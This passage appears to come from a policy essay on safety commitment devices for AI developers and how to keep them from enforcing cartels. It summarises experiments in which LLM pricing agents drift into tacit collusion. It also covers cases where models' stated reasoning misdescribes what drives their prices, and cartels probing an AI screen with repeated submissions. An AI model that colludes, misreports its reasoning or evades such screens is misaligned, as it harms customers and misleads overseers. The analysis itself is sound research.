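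### Why checking the code doesn't settle the matter

Knowing exactly what a contract does is not enough to predict what it will lead people to do. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two published designs for escrow, in which a contract holds the buyer's payment until a trade is complete. Both designs are meant to do the same thing, but only one still works when the parties can also make other binding commitments. In the other, the seller can commit to a strategy that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that did arrive, which costs the buyer a deposit.

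Landis and Schwartzbach also proved that testing for this weakness is PSPACE-hard in general, so no known method stays practical as the problem grows. The test is fast when there are only two parties and each can see the other's moves, but that case doesn't cover an agreement among four AI developers with private information about their own models.

Whether a contract works as a cartel also depends on facts about the market that aren't in the code. The earlier cap of 25 units of serving capacity produced the monopoly price because customers would pay 100 − Q. If they would pay only 60 − Q, each firm would choose to sell 20 units anyway and the cap would have no effect. A checker that reads only the contract can't distinguish these cases, but it can check whether any contract in the language makes a penalty depend on a price, a sale or a customer.

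### A template for a checkpoint

Suppose the device accepts a single sentence: "If a party's model scores at or above the threshold and the party continues training it without a safeguard certificate, the party forfeits the penalty." The parties may fill in five fields, and the same entries apply to every party.

| Field | Permitted entries | Example | What a price clause would need |
|---|---|---|---|
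| Measured quantity | One of six listed tests | Success rate at breaking into test computers unaided | A price |
| Threshold | 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% | 60% | An amount of money |
| Evidence | A signed report from one of three accredited testers | Tester B | A price list or sales record |
| Penalty | Half or all of the deposit | All | The same |
| Expiry | 3, 6, 9 or 12 months | 6 months | The same |

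The parties can't write the term "a firm that charges less than 50 forfeits its deposit". The measured quantity would have to be a price, and no price is on the list. They can't enter 50 as a threshold, and even if they could, the device would compare it with a test score. Nor can they submit an invoice as evidence, because the device accepts only reports on the six tests. The template also rules out a division of territories, because it has no field for a customer or a place, and firm-by-firm quotas, because no field can differ between parties.

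The template allows 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 576 contracts. A reviewer could read all of them before the device starts, which nobody could do for contracts written in a general-purpose language. The reviewer would still need to check whether each threshold is sensible for its test. A threshold set at a harmless skill would let a cartel delay better products, but the reviewer can remove that entry before any group of firms proposes it.

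### Signals and enforcement

The parties could still use the permitted entries as a code. A choice among four thresholds carries 2 bits of information, enough to tell the members of a cartel which of four firms should win the next large customer. The whole template allows 576 possible contracts, so it carries just over 9 bits each time the parties sign one. A ten-digit number that they could choose freely would carry about 33 bits. For example, any tester would treat a threshold of 60.00004995% as 60%, but the parties could use its last four digits to signal a price of 49.95.

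Existing standards for restricted instruments are much looser than this. *ERC-7291* (Orchid-Dev, Liew and colleagues, 2023), a draft standard for restricted digital money, gives each type of token a name and a web link, and the creator can put any text in either. Several of its functions also accept "additional data with no specified format", and anyone who edits the list of approved recipients can attach a comment. A designer worried about signalling would remove these fields or let a reviewer fill them in. If the reviewer also chooses the threshold, the parties can't signal through it.

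Executives who want to fix a price can already telephone each other, so a few bits encoded in a safety contract add little to what they can say, though an investigator may find a coded threshold harder to recognise than a phone call. More importantly, the device doesn't punish firms that ignore the signal. The members may all read a price of 49.95 in the threshold, but a firm that complies with the checkpoint loses none of its deposit, whether it charges 45 or 49.95.

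The earlier condition for a deposit to work, that (*q* − *f*) × *d* is above 1, leads to the same conclusion. If undercutting has no effect on a firm's test score or certificate, the device is as likely to punish a firm that undercuts (*q*) as one that doesn't (*f*). The product is then zero however large the deposit is, so the deposit can't enforce the price.

The device can still enforce a price if a permitted quantity changes with market conduct. Suppose the list of measured quantities includes total computing power. A firm that undercuts its rivals wins customers and needs more computing power to serve them. If undercutters exceed the limit 70% of the time and firms that keep to the agreed price exceed it 20% of the time, *q* − *f* is 0.5, and any deposit above 2 will hold the price, even though the template has no word for a price. The link is weaker for the computing power used in a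 single training run, which doesn't rise automatically with sales. A designer should therefore check, for each quantity on the list, whether a firm that competed harder would breach the limit more often.

A separate smart contract could also read the device's record and impose its own penalties based on it, and no restriction on the device's own language would prevent that.

### Purpose-bound money

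The closest working example of such a restriction comes from payments. In its *Purpose Bound Money (PBM) Technical Whitepaper* (2024, first published in June 2023), the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, describes how to limit what people can do with digital money without altering the money itself. The main example is a voucher.

The issuer transfers ordinary digital money into a smart contract, called the wrapper, which holds it as collateral and creates tokens of the same value. The issuer gives these tokens to the people who will spend them. When a holder sends a token, the wrapper checks the recipient. If the recipient is on a blacklist, the transfer fails. If the recipient is on the whitelist, for example as a participating shop, the wrapper releases the money to the recipient and usually destroys the token. In the standard drafted by Orchid-Dev and colleagues,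 a token sent to anyone else may stay wrapped when it is transferred. Once a token expires, the issuer can recover the money behind it.

The restriction binds the payer and ends with the payment. A shop that receives the money can use it for anything, including paying its own suppliers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore intends this, because money with permanent conditions attached would be a poor medium of exchange.

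DBS (2022), a Singaporean bank, announced a four-week live pilot from 27 October 2022 with up to 1,000 consumers and six merchants. Its main aim was to pay merchants immediately instead of in the one or two days that existing vouchers took. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Proposes Standards For Digital Money* reports plans for another trial, by Amazon and the Singapore-based companies Fazz and Grab, which would release an online shopper's payment only when the goods arrived. According to the law-firm site Charltons Quantum, the Monetary Authority of Singapore's programme ran more than ten trials and led to market-ready products such as programmable rewards and conditional payments. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* reports that in November 2026 the authority announced a sandbox, or supervised testing environment, that will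 combine programmable money with AI agents.

The trials are decent evidence that a wrapper can enforce a list of recipients in ordinary shops, but weaker evidence that it controls the effect of the money, because holders can get around it in two simple ways.

If tokens are transferable, holders can get around the spending restriction by reselling them. Someone with a $10 grocery voucher can sell it to a neighbour for $8 in cash, and the neighbour can spend it at an approved shop, where every check succeeds. The issuer can make tokens non-transferable, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore suggests for payments such as study grants, but the holder can still use the voucher to buy groceries for the neighbour in exchange for cash.

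The other way around a restriction requires no trick. The Straits Times' *What you should know about how tokenised digital money helps with* describes existing government vouchers worth $300 per household, half of which people could spend only at participating supermarkets. A household that would have spent $150 at supermarkets anyway can use the vouchers there and keep $150 of its own money for something else, so its grocery spending needn't change even though it used every voucher as intended.

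A safety device has the same limitation, since it restricts which promises it enforces but not the parties' other resources. But it has to meet a lower standard than a voucher scheme, which fails if it was meant to change what households buy and doesn't. The device only has to avoid giving a cartel a new means of enforcement.

### The cost of a narrow language

A more restrictive language is more likely to exclude a safety rule that someone later needs. *Pacta sunt servanda* (2021), which presents Stipula, a programming language for legal contracts, says that legal contracts are more general and expressive than financial ones. Safety rules probably resemble legal contracts in this respect, since they contain exceptions, duties to report and words like "adequate".

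Purpose-bound money shows how quickly users ask for conditions beyond a whitelist. Orchid-Dev and colleagues made the whitelist compulsory, but a reviewer in the discussion thread *EIP-7291* asked whether the instrument's "business logic" was limited to controlling access. The current draft also allows connections to outside systems, and deliberately leaves the rest of the logic undefined to give programmers as much flexibility as possible. A proposed extension, *ERC-7994*, would add "arbitrary custom conditions", on the grounds that real uses often need several conditions at once.

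One example in the draft standard shows why market terms are hard to keep out. An issuer may want no more than 50% of a series of vouchers to be spent at supermarkets, so it adds one module that counts supermarket spending and another that blocks payments over the limit. This condition is reasonable for a voucher, but it also caps one group of sellers' share of a market, and a few sellers who controlled the modules could use the same code to divide customers among themselves.

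AI developers would face similar pressure. A list of tests drafted in 2025 might well have covered only what a single model can do. After the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, a sensible new rule might have limited how many agents can work together unsupervised, but the template has no field for such a limit. A limit on the total number of agents a company runs would be an output quota, like the earlier cap on serving capacity. A limit on the number of agents that can exchange messages within one task addresses the danger more directly and leaves each company free to serve any number of customers.

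The device can't enforce the rule until somebody notices that difference and writes the new template. In the meantime, developers could use an ordinary court-enforced contract, with all the antitrust risk that joint limits already carry. The delay seems worth accepting for most rules, since a device that accepts custom conditions offers outsiders little protection. It would be hardest to accept for limits on total computing power, which are easy to verify but also cap output.

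## Using an AI system to refuse market terms

A designer could let the parties write terms in ordinary language and have an AI system, the screen, read each term and refuse those that restrict competition. The designer would then not have to write a new template for each unforeseen rule. The screen might distinguish a limit on messages between agents from an output quota even if nobody had anticipated either rule.

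### Three designs and the texts they follow

Three existing proposals contain parts of such a system. *Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Olasunkanmi, proposes AI agents that carry out a state's instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. It adapts O'Keefe and co-authors' proposal for law-following AI, in which agents would refuse to break the law in general. Forethought has sketched AI arbitration, in which AI adjudicators settle contract disputes cheaply.

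| Design | Who instructs the AI | Which text governs | What happens if the text is unclear | Refusing market terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty-following AI | The state that deploys it | A designated treaty | It consults other sources, then refuses if a breach is too likely | An extension |
| Law-following AI | The person or body it works for | The law that applies | It would presumably need a similar risk test | Part of the design wherever the law bans cartels |
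| AI arbitration | Both parties, through a clause in their contract | The contract | The adjudicator decides, and a human can hear an appeal | An extension |

Suppose a treaty bars any training run above 10²⁴ operations. An official asks a treaty-following agent to train two parts of a model separately, each just under the limit, and then merge them. In the procedure that Maas and Olasunkanmi outline, the agent first checks whether the request raises an issue under the treaty. It then finds the relevant clause and works out the plausible readings, since the limit might apply to each run or to the finished model. If the treaty doesn't settle this, the agent can consult other international law, or the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty, and rank the readings. Finally, it estimates how likely the plan is to breach the treaty and compares that with an "acceptable legal risk",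 which the treaty may define. If the acceptable risk is 10% and the agent's estimate is 60%, the agent refuses.

This procedure has no rule about competition. Maas and Olasunkanmi call their framework "substance-agnostic", so an agent would follow a treaty that divides export markets just as it would follow one that limits AI capabilities. It would refuse market terms only if the drafters banned them in the treaty or in a second text given to the agent. The proposal also covers only agents that states deploy, so applying it to companies would mean extending it. Because AI agents can process very long texts, Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest treaties that set different obligations for different parties, with rules for individual data centres. A device that has to exclude firm-by-firm quotas would need to give up that flexibility.

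Law-following AI comes closest to building in a refusal of market terms, because the law already prohibits cartels. But US courts haven't settled whether the same law lets developers jointly limit the pace of development, so a cautious law-following agent might refuse capability limits as well as price terms.

In Forethought's sketch, companies opt in through standard clauses. In a dispute, the AI adjudicator takes evidence from each side through private channels, investigates disputed facts, and where possible carries out the remedy itself, for example by releasing a deposit. Audits check a sample of its cases. The process is meant to produce a fair decision between the parties, which two members of a cartel could also want. Unless the adjudicator refuses market terms, they could use it to enforce an agreement that they cannot now take to court.

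An AI system could refuse a term when the parties sign it or later, when somebody asks for the penalty. Waiting would give the system more information about the term's effects, but the parties couldn't rely on the promise in the meantime. With a deposit (*d*) of 2 and an auditor who catches 80% of defectors (*q*) and wrongly reports 10% of firms that hold back (*f*), the product (*q* − *f*) × *d* is 1.4, above the threshold of 1 that makes holding back worthwhile. If there is a 30% chance that the AI system will mistake the safety term for a market term and cancel the penalty, the product falls to 0.98 and the deposit no longer deters anyone. A wrong refusal at signing only delays the agreement, so signing is the better time for the system to decide.

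### What a screen can take into account

The main argument for an AI screen is that it can use facts outside the text. With an estimate of demand, it could work out whether the earlier cap of 25 units of serving capacity would raise prices. It could also check whether every party's next model will reach a proposed threshold, or whether the only accredited tester has a long waiting list. It might have questioned why the German carmakers needed a common size for their AdBlue tanks when they could fit larger ones.

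An AI screen needs information about demand, costs and release plans to judge market effects, and competitors shouldn't share that information with each other. A public authority could supply it to the screen alone, but a leak would help a cartel more than the screen's refusals would hurt it. The screen also doesn't give the kind of guarantee that a list of templates does, and Rice's theorem applies to it as to any other program.

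The evidence on AI systems' legal skill is mixed. Maas and Olasunkanmi report an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The scores ranged from average to superior, with some near-perfect, but the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. In another experiment, Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe the method for identifying customary international law without applying it. Language models are also still sensitive to small changes in wording, which matters a great deal when the parties choose the wording.

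### Error rates and repeated attempts

Suppose companies submit 1,000 terms, of which 50 are market terms. The screen catches 95% of the market terms and wrongly refuses 5% of the others.

| | Refused | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market terms | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Other terms | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| All terms | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

The screen refuses about 95 terms, half of them wrongly, and lets two or three market terms through. Market terms make up 1 in 20 of the terms proposed but only about 1 in 360 of those accepted. That reduction is useful, but the screen also blocks dozens of legitimate agreements, some of which may address urgent dangers. If only 5 of the 1,000 were market terms, fewer than one refusal in ten would be correct, and people would probably start to ignore the refusals.

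These error rates may be optimistic. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) notes that the boundary between harmful collusion and useful cooperation depends on context, and that current detection algorithms have difficulty drawing it. The paper also warns that penalising every form of coordination can make AI agents too cautious to cooperate legitimately.

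Companies whose terms are wrongly refused need a way to resubmit them, but a cartel can use the same process to resubmit market terms. If a market term has a 5% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| Tries allowed per term | Market terms accepted, of 50 | Other terms refused every time, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
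| 2 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 32.1 | 0.0 |

Allowing a second try removes almost all of the wrong refusals but lets through two or three more market terms. Later tries help honest companies very little, so a limit of two tries seems about right, with a human reviewing anything the screen refuses twice.

In practice the attempts won't be independent. If a screen always gives the same answer to the same text, a cartel gains nothing by resubmitting it unchanged, and some honest terms will be wrongly refused every time for the same reason. But a cartel learns from each refusal, so its later attempts may have a better than 5% chance of passing. If its members have a copy of the screen, they can also practise in private, which a limit on official submissions won't prevent.

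Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can slightly modify an AI agent with a bad record and redeploy it under a new name. The device should therefore count each company's attempts on each subject, whichever agent submits the text. A subsidiary that proposes the same cap in different words would use up the parent's second try.

Logs make the limit easier to enforce. If the device keeps every draft, a reviewer can compare the refused version with the accepted one and check whether the change altered the term's effect or only its wording. Private plaintiffs might try to obtain such a log in court. That risk should discourage cartels, but it may also discourage honest developers from submitting anything.

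A second reader, either another AI system or a person, can reduce the number of market terms that get through. If two readers make independent mistakes and both must accept a term, the chance that a market term passes falls from 5% to 0.25%, and at least one of 20 tries succeeds only 5% of the time. However, the pair wrongly refuses almost 10% of other terms. Two AI systems may also share training data and weaknesses. If half of each reader's 5% misses come from wording that misleads both, at least one of 20 tries succeeds about 40% of the time. A second copy of the same model would therefore add almost no protection, and a person who reviews a random sample of accepted terms may add more protection than a third AI system would.

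### Experiments on price collusion between language models

The 95% in this arithmetic is an assumption. The experiments described here don't measure it, because the language models in them set prices or quantities rather than judging agreements. The experiments are still relevant, because a model that drifts into collusion or misreports its reasons would be a questionable choice for screening agreements.

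Most of these studies use the same simple market, in which two AI agents repeatedly set prices for similar products that cost 1 to make. The agents see past prices and their own profits, but can't talk to each other. The competitive price, at which neither agent gains by changing only its own price, is about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran this market with GPT-4 for 300 rounds, 21 times with each of two prompts. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts, although neither told the agents to collude. They rose further under the prompt that warned against undermining profit than under the one that mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales.

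Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested ways to bring prices down. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the prompt about protecting profit led to an average of 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24. Subtracting expected damages from the agents' profits reduced it to 0.08, even though nobody told the agents how the deduction worked. The other prompt, with no intervention, led to an average of −0.17, so changing the prompt's wording moved prices more than either the warning or the damages did. These figures are rough because there were only seven runs per condition.

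Direct instructions can have an even larger effect. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, when told to value long-run profit, two agents based on DeepSeek-R1 priced 22% above the competitive level and two GPT-5-mini agents priced 57% above it. When told to avoid collusion, the GPT-5-mini agents priced 29% below the competitive level, close to cost. This suggests that the model can act on the word "collusion" without a definition, but overcorrects. A screen with the same tendency would refuse many legitimate safety terms. The result comes from five runs per condition, and setting a low price is much easier than recognising a disguised market term.

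In the same experiments, a larger version of the DeepSeek model paired with a smaller one still kept prices 21% above the competitive level. When a language model was paired with a simpler learning algorithm, prices were only 2% to 8% above it. Pricing is a different task from screening, but this gives some reason to doubt that a smaller version of the same model counts as an independent second reader.

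Wording that sounds harmless can matter too. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two Google Gemini agents choose how much of two products to make. With a prompt about efficiency, each agent specialised in one product after two rounds, fully dividing the market. They reached only a partial division, after five rounds, when the prompt was about beating the competitor. The test was informal, with ten rounds per prompt, and dividing up products can really be efficient, but someone who instructs a screen to approve "efficient" terms should check which terms the model treats as efficient.

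High prices alone don't show that a cartel exists, because a cartel also needs a way to punish members who cheat. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and comparing how its rival behaved in the two markets. Of nine pricing agents that were prompted but not trained further, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, while a firm maximising only its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

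Tran and Yu also trained small models against scripted rivals. One model learned not to provoke a rival that copied its last price, and another learned to match the price cuts of a rival that cheated. When each model then played against a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about the same profit, so an investigator who looked only at prices could not have told the pairs apart. Only the second pair responded to price cuts, and even that pair deterred cheating in just four of nine training runs, and only when the cuts were large.

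This finding makes refusal more important for a commitment device. If pricing agents often keep prices high but rarely punish cheating, a device that accepted a market term would give them the enforcement they lack. The evidence is less clear when agents can talk. *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, a survey by Ghaemi, describes auction experiments in which agents with a chat channel took turns winning and punished those who broke the arrangement. But when Tran and Yu gave trading agents one message per round, the agents mostly proposed acting together, never threatened each other and did not respond to cheating. Tran and Yu tested few of the most capable models and caution that their results don't rule out collusion by such agents.

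The agents' written reasoning didn't reliably match what they did. In Tran and Yu's experiments, some open-weight models (models anyone can download) wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared what nine models wrote about their pricing, in markets of two and three firms, with the factors that statistically predicted it. The most collusive model wrote that it intended to cooperate but misdescribed what drove its prices. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of how three firms influenced one another, but still kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring a model's reasoning can't be the only safeguard against collusion. For the same reason, a log of the screen's explanations helps a reviewer find suspicious cases but doesn't prove how the screen reached its decisions.

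### Who tests the screen, and what it may decide

Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states could test treaty-following agents until all parties accept their readings of the treaty, even if nobody can confirm how the agents reason. That may work when the treaty affects only the parties. But the parties' acceptance is the wrong standard for a system meant to refuse market terms, because the parties may be the cartel, and they would be most satisfied with a system that let their terms through. They may also have built it, since the companies most likely to sign a capability limit make the leading models. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that developers shape their models' values and could manipulate answers through further training or hidden prompts. An authority that represents customers should therefore choose the model, write and publish its instructions, and test it.

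The authority would need quite a large test. A screen that misses 5% of market terms has about a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row, so a perfect score on 59 examples only just supports the 95% claim. The examples also have to resemble what a cartel would write after several refusals, because a screen that catches blunt price clauses might do much worse on those. The authority would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model.

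Given these weaknesses, it seems safer to let the screen refuse terms but not approve anything outside the approved templates. The templates would exclude prices and territories with certainty, and the screen would check the remaining terms for suspicious thresholds. The parties could not vary the wording, so they would lose most of the advantage of repeated attempts. A limit on messages between agents would still have to wait for a new template, but an AI system could draft one quickly for the reviewer to check.

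## Restricting what the device can measure

If a market term gets past the templates and the screen, the device still needs evidence of a breach before it can impose a penalty. If it never receives prices, sales or customer lists, it can't use them to punish a firm for, say, cutting its prices.

This protection is limited because, as with the earlier limit on total computing power, a device can still enforce a price through any permitted measurement that tracks sales. Noise in the measurement increases the deposit the cartel needs but doesn't prevent the cartel. Suppose the device reads only the electricity meters at each firm's data centres. A firm that keeps to the agreed price uses about 100 units a week, and one that undercuts it uses about 120 because it serves more customers. If weekly use typically varies by 5 units around those averages, a threshold of 110 catches about 98% of undercutters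 and wrongly catches about 2% of the other firms. A deposit of 1.05 is then enough to hold the price, by the earlier condition that (*q* − *f*) × *d* must be above 1. If use varies by 20 units, the same threshold catches 69% of undercutters and 31% of the other firms, and the deposit has to be about 2.6.

A designer therefore has to choose measurements that barely change with sales, and then reveal as little of them as possible. Arms-control inspectors have worked on the second task for decades.

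### Revealing one fact and hiding the rest

An inspector who verifies the dismantling of nuclear weapons has to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but detailed measurements would reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is a sealed detector and computer that take the measurements and display only a result, such as a green light if the container holds more than an agreed mass of plutonium. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such systems between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. The difficulty is that the warhead's owner fears the device will leak design information, while the inspector fears that someone has rigged the result.

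The equivalent for AI would be a sealed box in a data centre that reads the size of each training job and shows whether it exceeds the limit. Its electronics would be fairly simple. But the box would still receive the sensitive data, so new software could make it monitor sales.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a physical version in which the detectors never record the secret. The inspector has one warhead that he trusts, perhaps because he picked it from a deployed missile, and wants to know whether another item is identical. A beam of neutrons passes through each item onto a grid of detectors, which count the neutrons that arrive.

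Before the test, the owner secretly preloads each detector with enough counts that a real warhead would bring it to an agreed total. If the total is 1,000, the owner preloads 700 counts where a real warhead would add 300, and 550 where it would add 450. A real warhead then leaves about 1,000 counts in every detector, which the inspector could have predicted without the test. A fake that adds 500 counts where a real warhead would add 300 leaves 1,200, an excess of 200 that is far larger than the usual random variation of about 32.

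That random variation could itself leak information, because neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. The preloads therefore have to vary too. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so with independent Poisson preloads averaging 700 and 550, the totals at both positions follow the same distribution, with an average of 1,000.

The owner could cheat by preparing preloads that match a fake. The inspector guards against this by choosing at random which sealed set of preloads goes with the trusted warhead and which with the item under test. An owner who has prepared a different set for each goes undetected only if the inspector happens to pair them as the owner hoped, and the chance of that is one half. The chance of going undetected through five rounds with fresh preloads is 1 in 32. The 2014 paper reported simulated tests of the idea,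 and a team including Glaser and Goldston demonstrated it in 2016 with arrangements of metal cubes.

For AI compute, a developer could prove mathematically that a declared training run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations, without showing anyone the model or its data. Such proofs still take a lot of computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a network with 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Large language models have more than 10,000 times as many parameters and take many steps to train, so even large improvements since 2024 would leave proofs for frontier training impractical. A proof about the declared run also doesn't rule out an undeclared one elsewhere.

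Secure enclaves are much further along. An enclave is a sealed area of a processor that keeps its code and data hidden even from the computer's owner. Schlegel and Sun (2025) explain in *Conditional Recall* that outsiders can't read the data or alter the data or code, and that the enclave can prove remotely which code it is running. Nvidia's Hopper generation of AI chips already supports this kind of protected computing, and Schlegel and Sun put the slowdown within 7%. An enclave could receive a developer's logs, count the operations in each run and release one word.

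Schlegel and Sun also list known attacks that infer secrets from timing, from the processor's predictions of what to compute next, or from patterns of memory access. Physical access increases the risk. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and extract the keys that prove an enclave is genuine. Cloud customers can hope that their provider won't do this, but in a safety agreement the party under inspection has physical access to the chips.

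As of 2026, enclaves are sold commercially but need better physical protection for this job, zero-knowledge proofs work only for small models, and information barriers for AI compute exist mainly as designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that many technologies in the wider field had yet to be built or stress-tested.

### Metering chips or limiting how many can be linked

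The chip itself could take the measurement and apply the limit. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines two such controls for exported AI chips. With offline licensing, a chip does a set amount of work and then needs a new licence, signed with a secret key, to continue. With a "fixed set", a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a limited group of other chips.

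These controls affect the market very differently. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in sustained use would take about 290 days to use up a licence for 10²² operations. If a language model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each token (a word or part of one), that licence allows at most 50 billion tokens. Developers charge for tokens, so allocating these licences also allocates their output. Halving every licence has the same effect as the earlier cap of 25 units of serving capacity, and it needs no separate penalty because the chips stop working when their licences run out.

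Suppose a fixed set allows at most 320 linked chips. In 90 days, they can complete a training run of about 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty described earlier. But a company can own a thousand of these sets and serve as many customers as it can attract, since one copy of a model usually runs on far fewer than 320 chips. A firm that undercuts its rivals can buy more sets to meet demand without getting any closer to the limit.

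The fixed set is also the weaker safety measure. The same 320 chips can run for a year and perform four times as many operations. Separate groups of chips can also work together if they need to exchange little data. Douillard and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, trained language models on eight groups of processors that communicated 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and being scored, also uses much of its computation for attempts that separate groups can make independently. A metered licence would count all of this work, which makes it harder to evade, but a cartel would also want that measurement.

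A designer might try to meter training but not customer requests. Nvidia did something similar in 2021, when it sold a graphics card that was supposed to slow down when mining cryptocurrency but not when running games. Nvidia soon accidentally released a test driver that disabled the limiter, and by 2022 miners had software to get around it. Training leaves different traces from answering requests, such as constant updates to the model's parameters, but an AI developer would have more money and expertise to disguise training than the miners had.

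A more ambitious design could make that distinction with more information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which adds a separate processor in a tamper-protected enclosure to monitor how an AI chip is used and check that use against agreed rules. Anyone could inspect the software, and the rules could change after the chips are sold. Changing the rules would let the device adapt to new dangers, but it would also let a processor that counts linked chips this year count tokens next year. The limits on what the device can measure would therefore depend on who can approve an update.

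| Setting | Who could change it | What a cartel could do with that power |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a metered licence | Whoever holds the signing key, at each renewal | Cut everyone's output, or starve one firm |
| Linked-chip limit built in at the factory | Nobody after the sale | Very little, but mistakes last as long as the chips |
| Linked-chip limit set in firmware (the chip's built-in software) | Usually the chipmaker | Delay a rival's larger model, with the chipmaker's help |
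| FlexHEG rules | Whoever's signatures the processor accepts | Add a count of tokens or customer requests |

It seems best to fix the list of measured quantities in hardware and let only the thresholds change, with each change signed by a public authority. Thresholds could then rise as safeguards improve, without new chips. But a danger that calls for a new kind of measurement would require replacing chips across the industry, which takes years. In such cases the authority could allow a temporary external monitor, which is easier to remove than a feature built into every chip.

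### How shared records help a cartel

Even if the device punishes only safety breaches, its reports may help the parties punish each other. Cong and He (2017) showed in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* how this can happen when competitors keep a shared record.

In their model, two established sellers compete on price, and buyers come only in some periods. Each seller sees only whether it made a sale. Suppose buyers come on four days out of five, and the sellers have agreed to charge a high price and share the customers. A seller that sells nothing today can't tell whether no buyers came or the other seller undercut it. To deter cheating, it has to start a price war in either case, so even when both sellers are honest, a war breaks out after five days of cooperation on average. This makes the cartel much less profitable.

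Sellers who maintain a blockchain together also see total sales. If the total is zero, no customers came. If it is positive and one seller sold nothing, the other one cheated. Cong and He prove that when only the established sellers share the record, they can sustain at least as many collusive outcomes as before, because better monitoring lets them reserve price wars for actual cheating.

In their full result, consumers can end up better or worse off overall. The same technology also lets an honest newcomer promise automatic compensation if it fails to deliver, which makes it easier for the newcomer to win customers and compete with established sellers. A safety device for AI developers would bring the monitoring without this benefit, unless it also helped new developers prove that their models are safe.

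Publishing total compute use would work much like the sellers' ledger. Suppose four developers each use 100 units of computing power a month, so the device publishes a total of 400, and then one developer's use falls to 90. Demand is probably weak everywhere if the total has fallen to 360, but if it is still about 400, a rival has probably taken that developer's customers. If there were only two developers, each could subtract its own use from the total and know the other's exactly. Developers would not need the device to penalize a rival, because they could respond by cutting their own prices.

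Evaluation dates are sensitive too, because a developer that can see when a rival has booked a dangerous-capability test knows roughly when the rival's next model will arrive. If developers had quietly agreed not to release anything before June, they could check the bookings to make sure nobody was preparing to launch early. Each could then delay its own model without worrying that a rival would release first, and customers would wait longer.

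### What to release, when and to whom

The device could report only pass or fail. This hides a developer's exact use of computing power, but a cartel could still use the result to catch cheats unless the threshold is far from the amounts firms ordinarily use. If firms in a cartel agree to use 25 units each and one uses 37.5, a limit of 30 exposes the cheat, whereas every firm passes under a limit of 100.

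Reporting only a pass or fail weakens verification because it doesn't show how close a developer is to the limit. A developer at 20% of the limit and one at 95% both pass, so nobody sees the second one approaching it. A faulty instrument that passes everyone could also go unnoticed for a long time. The verifier therefore needs to keep the underlying figures, even if the parties never see them.

Delay makes information less useful to a cartel because cheating pays for longer before the others respond. In the first payoff table, a firm that cheats gets 4 a period instead of 3, and everyone gets 1 once the others find out. Suppose the firms learn of cheating only from the device's reports, *L* months after it starts, and that each month's profit counts for δ times as much as the previous month's. Cheating is worth 4 − 3δ^*L*, on a scale where permanent cooperation is worth 3, so the firms keep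 cooperating only if δ^*L* is at least 1/3.

If δ is 0.9, because the firms are impatient or expect the market to change soon, a delay of 11 months breaks the cartel. If δ is 0.98, it takes 55 months. If the firms can see each other's prices on a website, the delay achieves nothing. The verifier should receive the data immediately, and only the parties' access should be delayed, because otherwise a 90-day training run would finish long before anyone could object. A developer that wants to know whether its rivals are complying today would still have to trust the verifier.

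Cong and He suggest separating the record-keepers from the users, so that sellers can't use the record to police a cartel. A safety device could do the same by sending its measurements to a neutral body, either a public authority or an independent tester, which would pass only the verdicts to the parties. The same body would take bookings for evaluations, and could run the tests in confidential slots and announce nothing until a model's release. The parties would then be unable to check the evidence themselves, and would all depend on one body that someone could bribe or hack. A second recipient that rechecks a random sample would help against bribery, but data could leak from it too.

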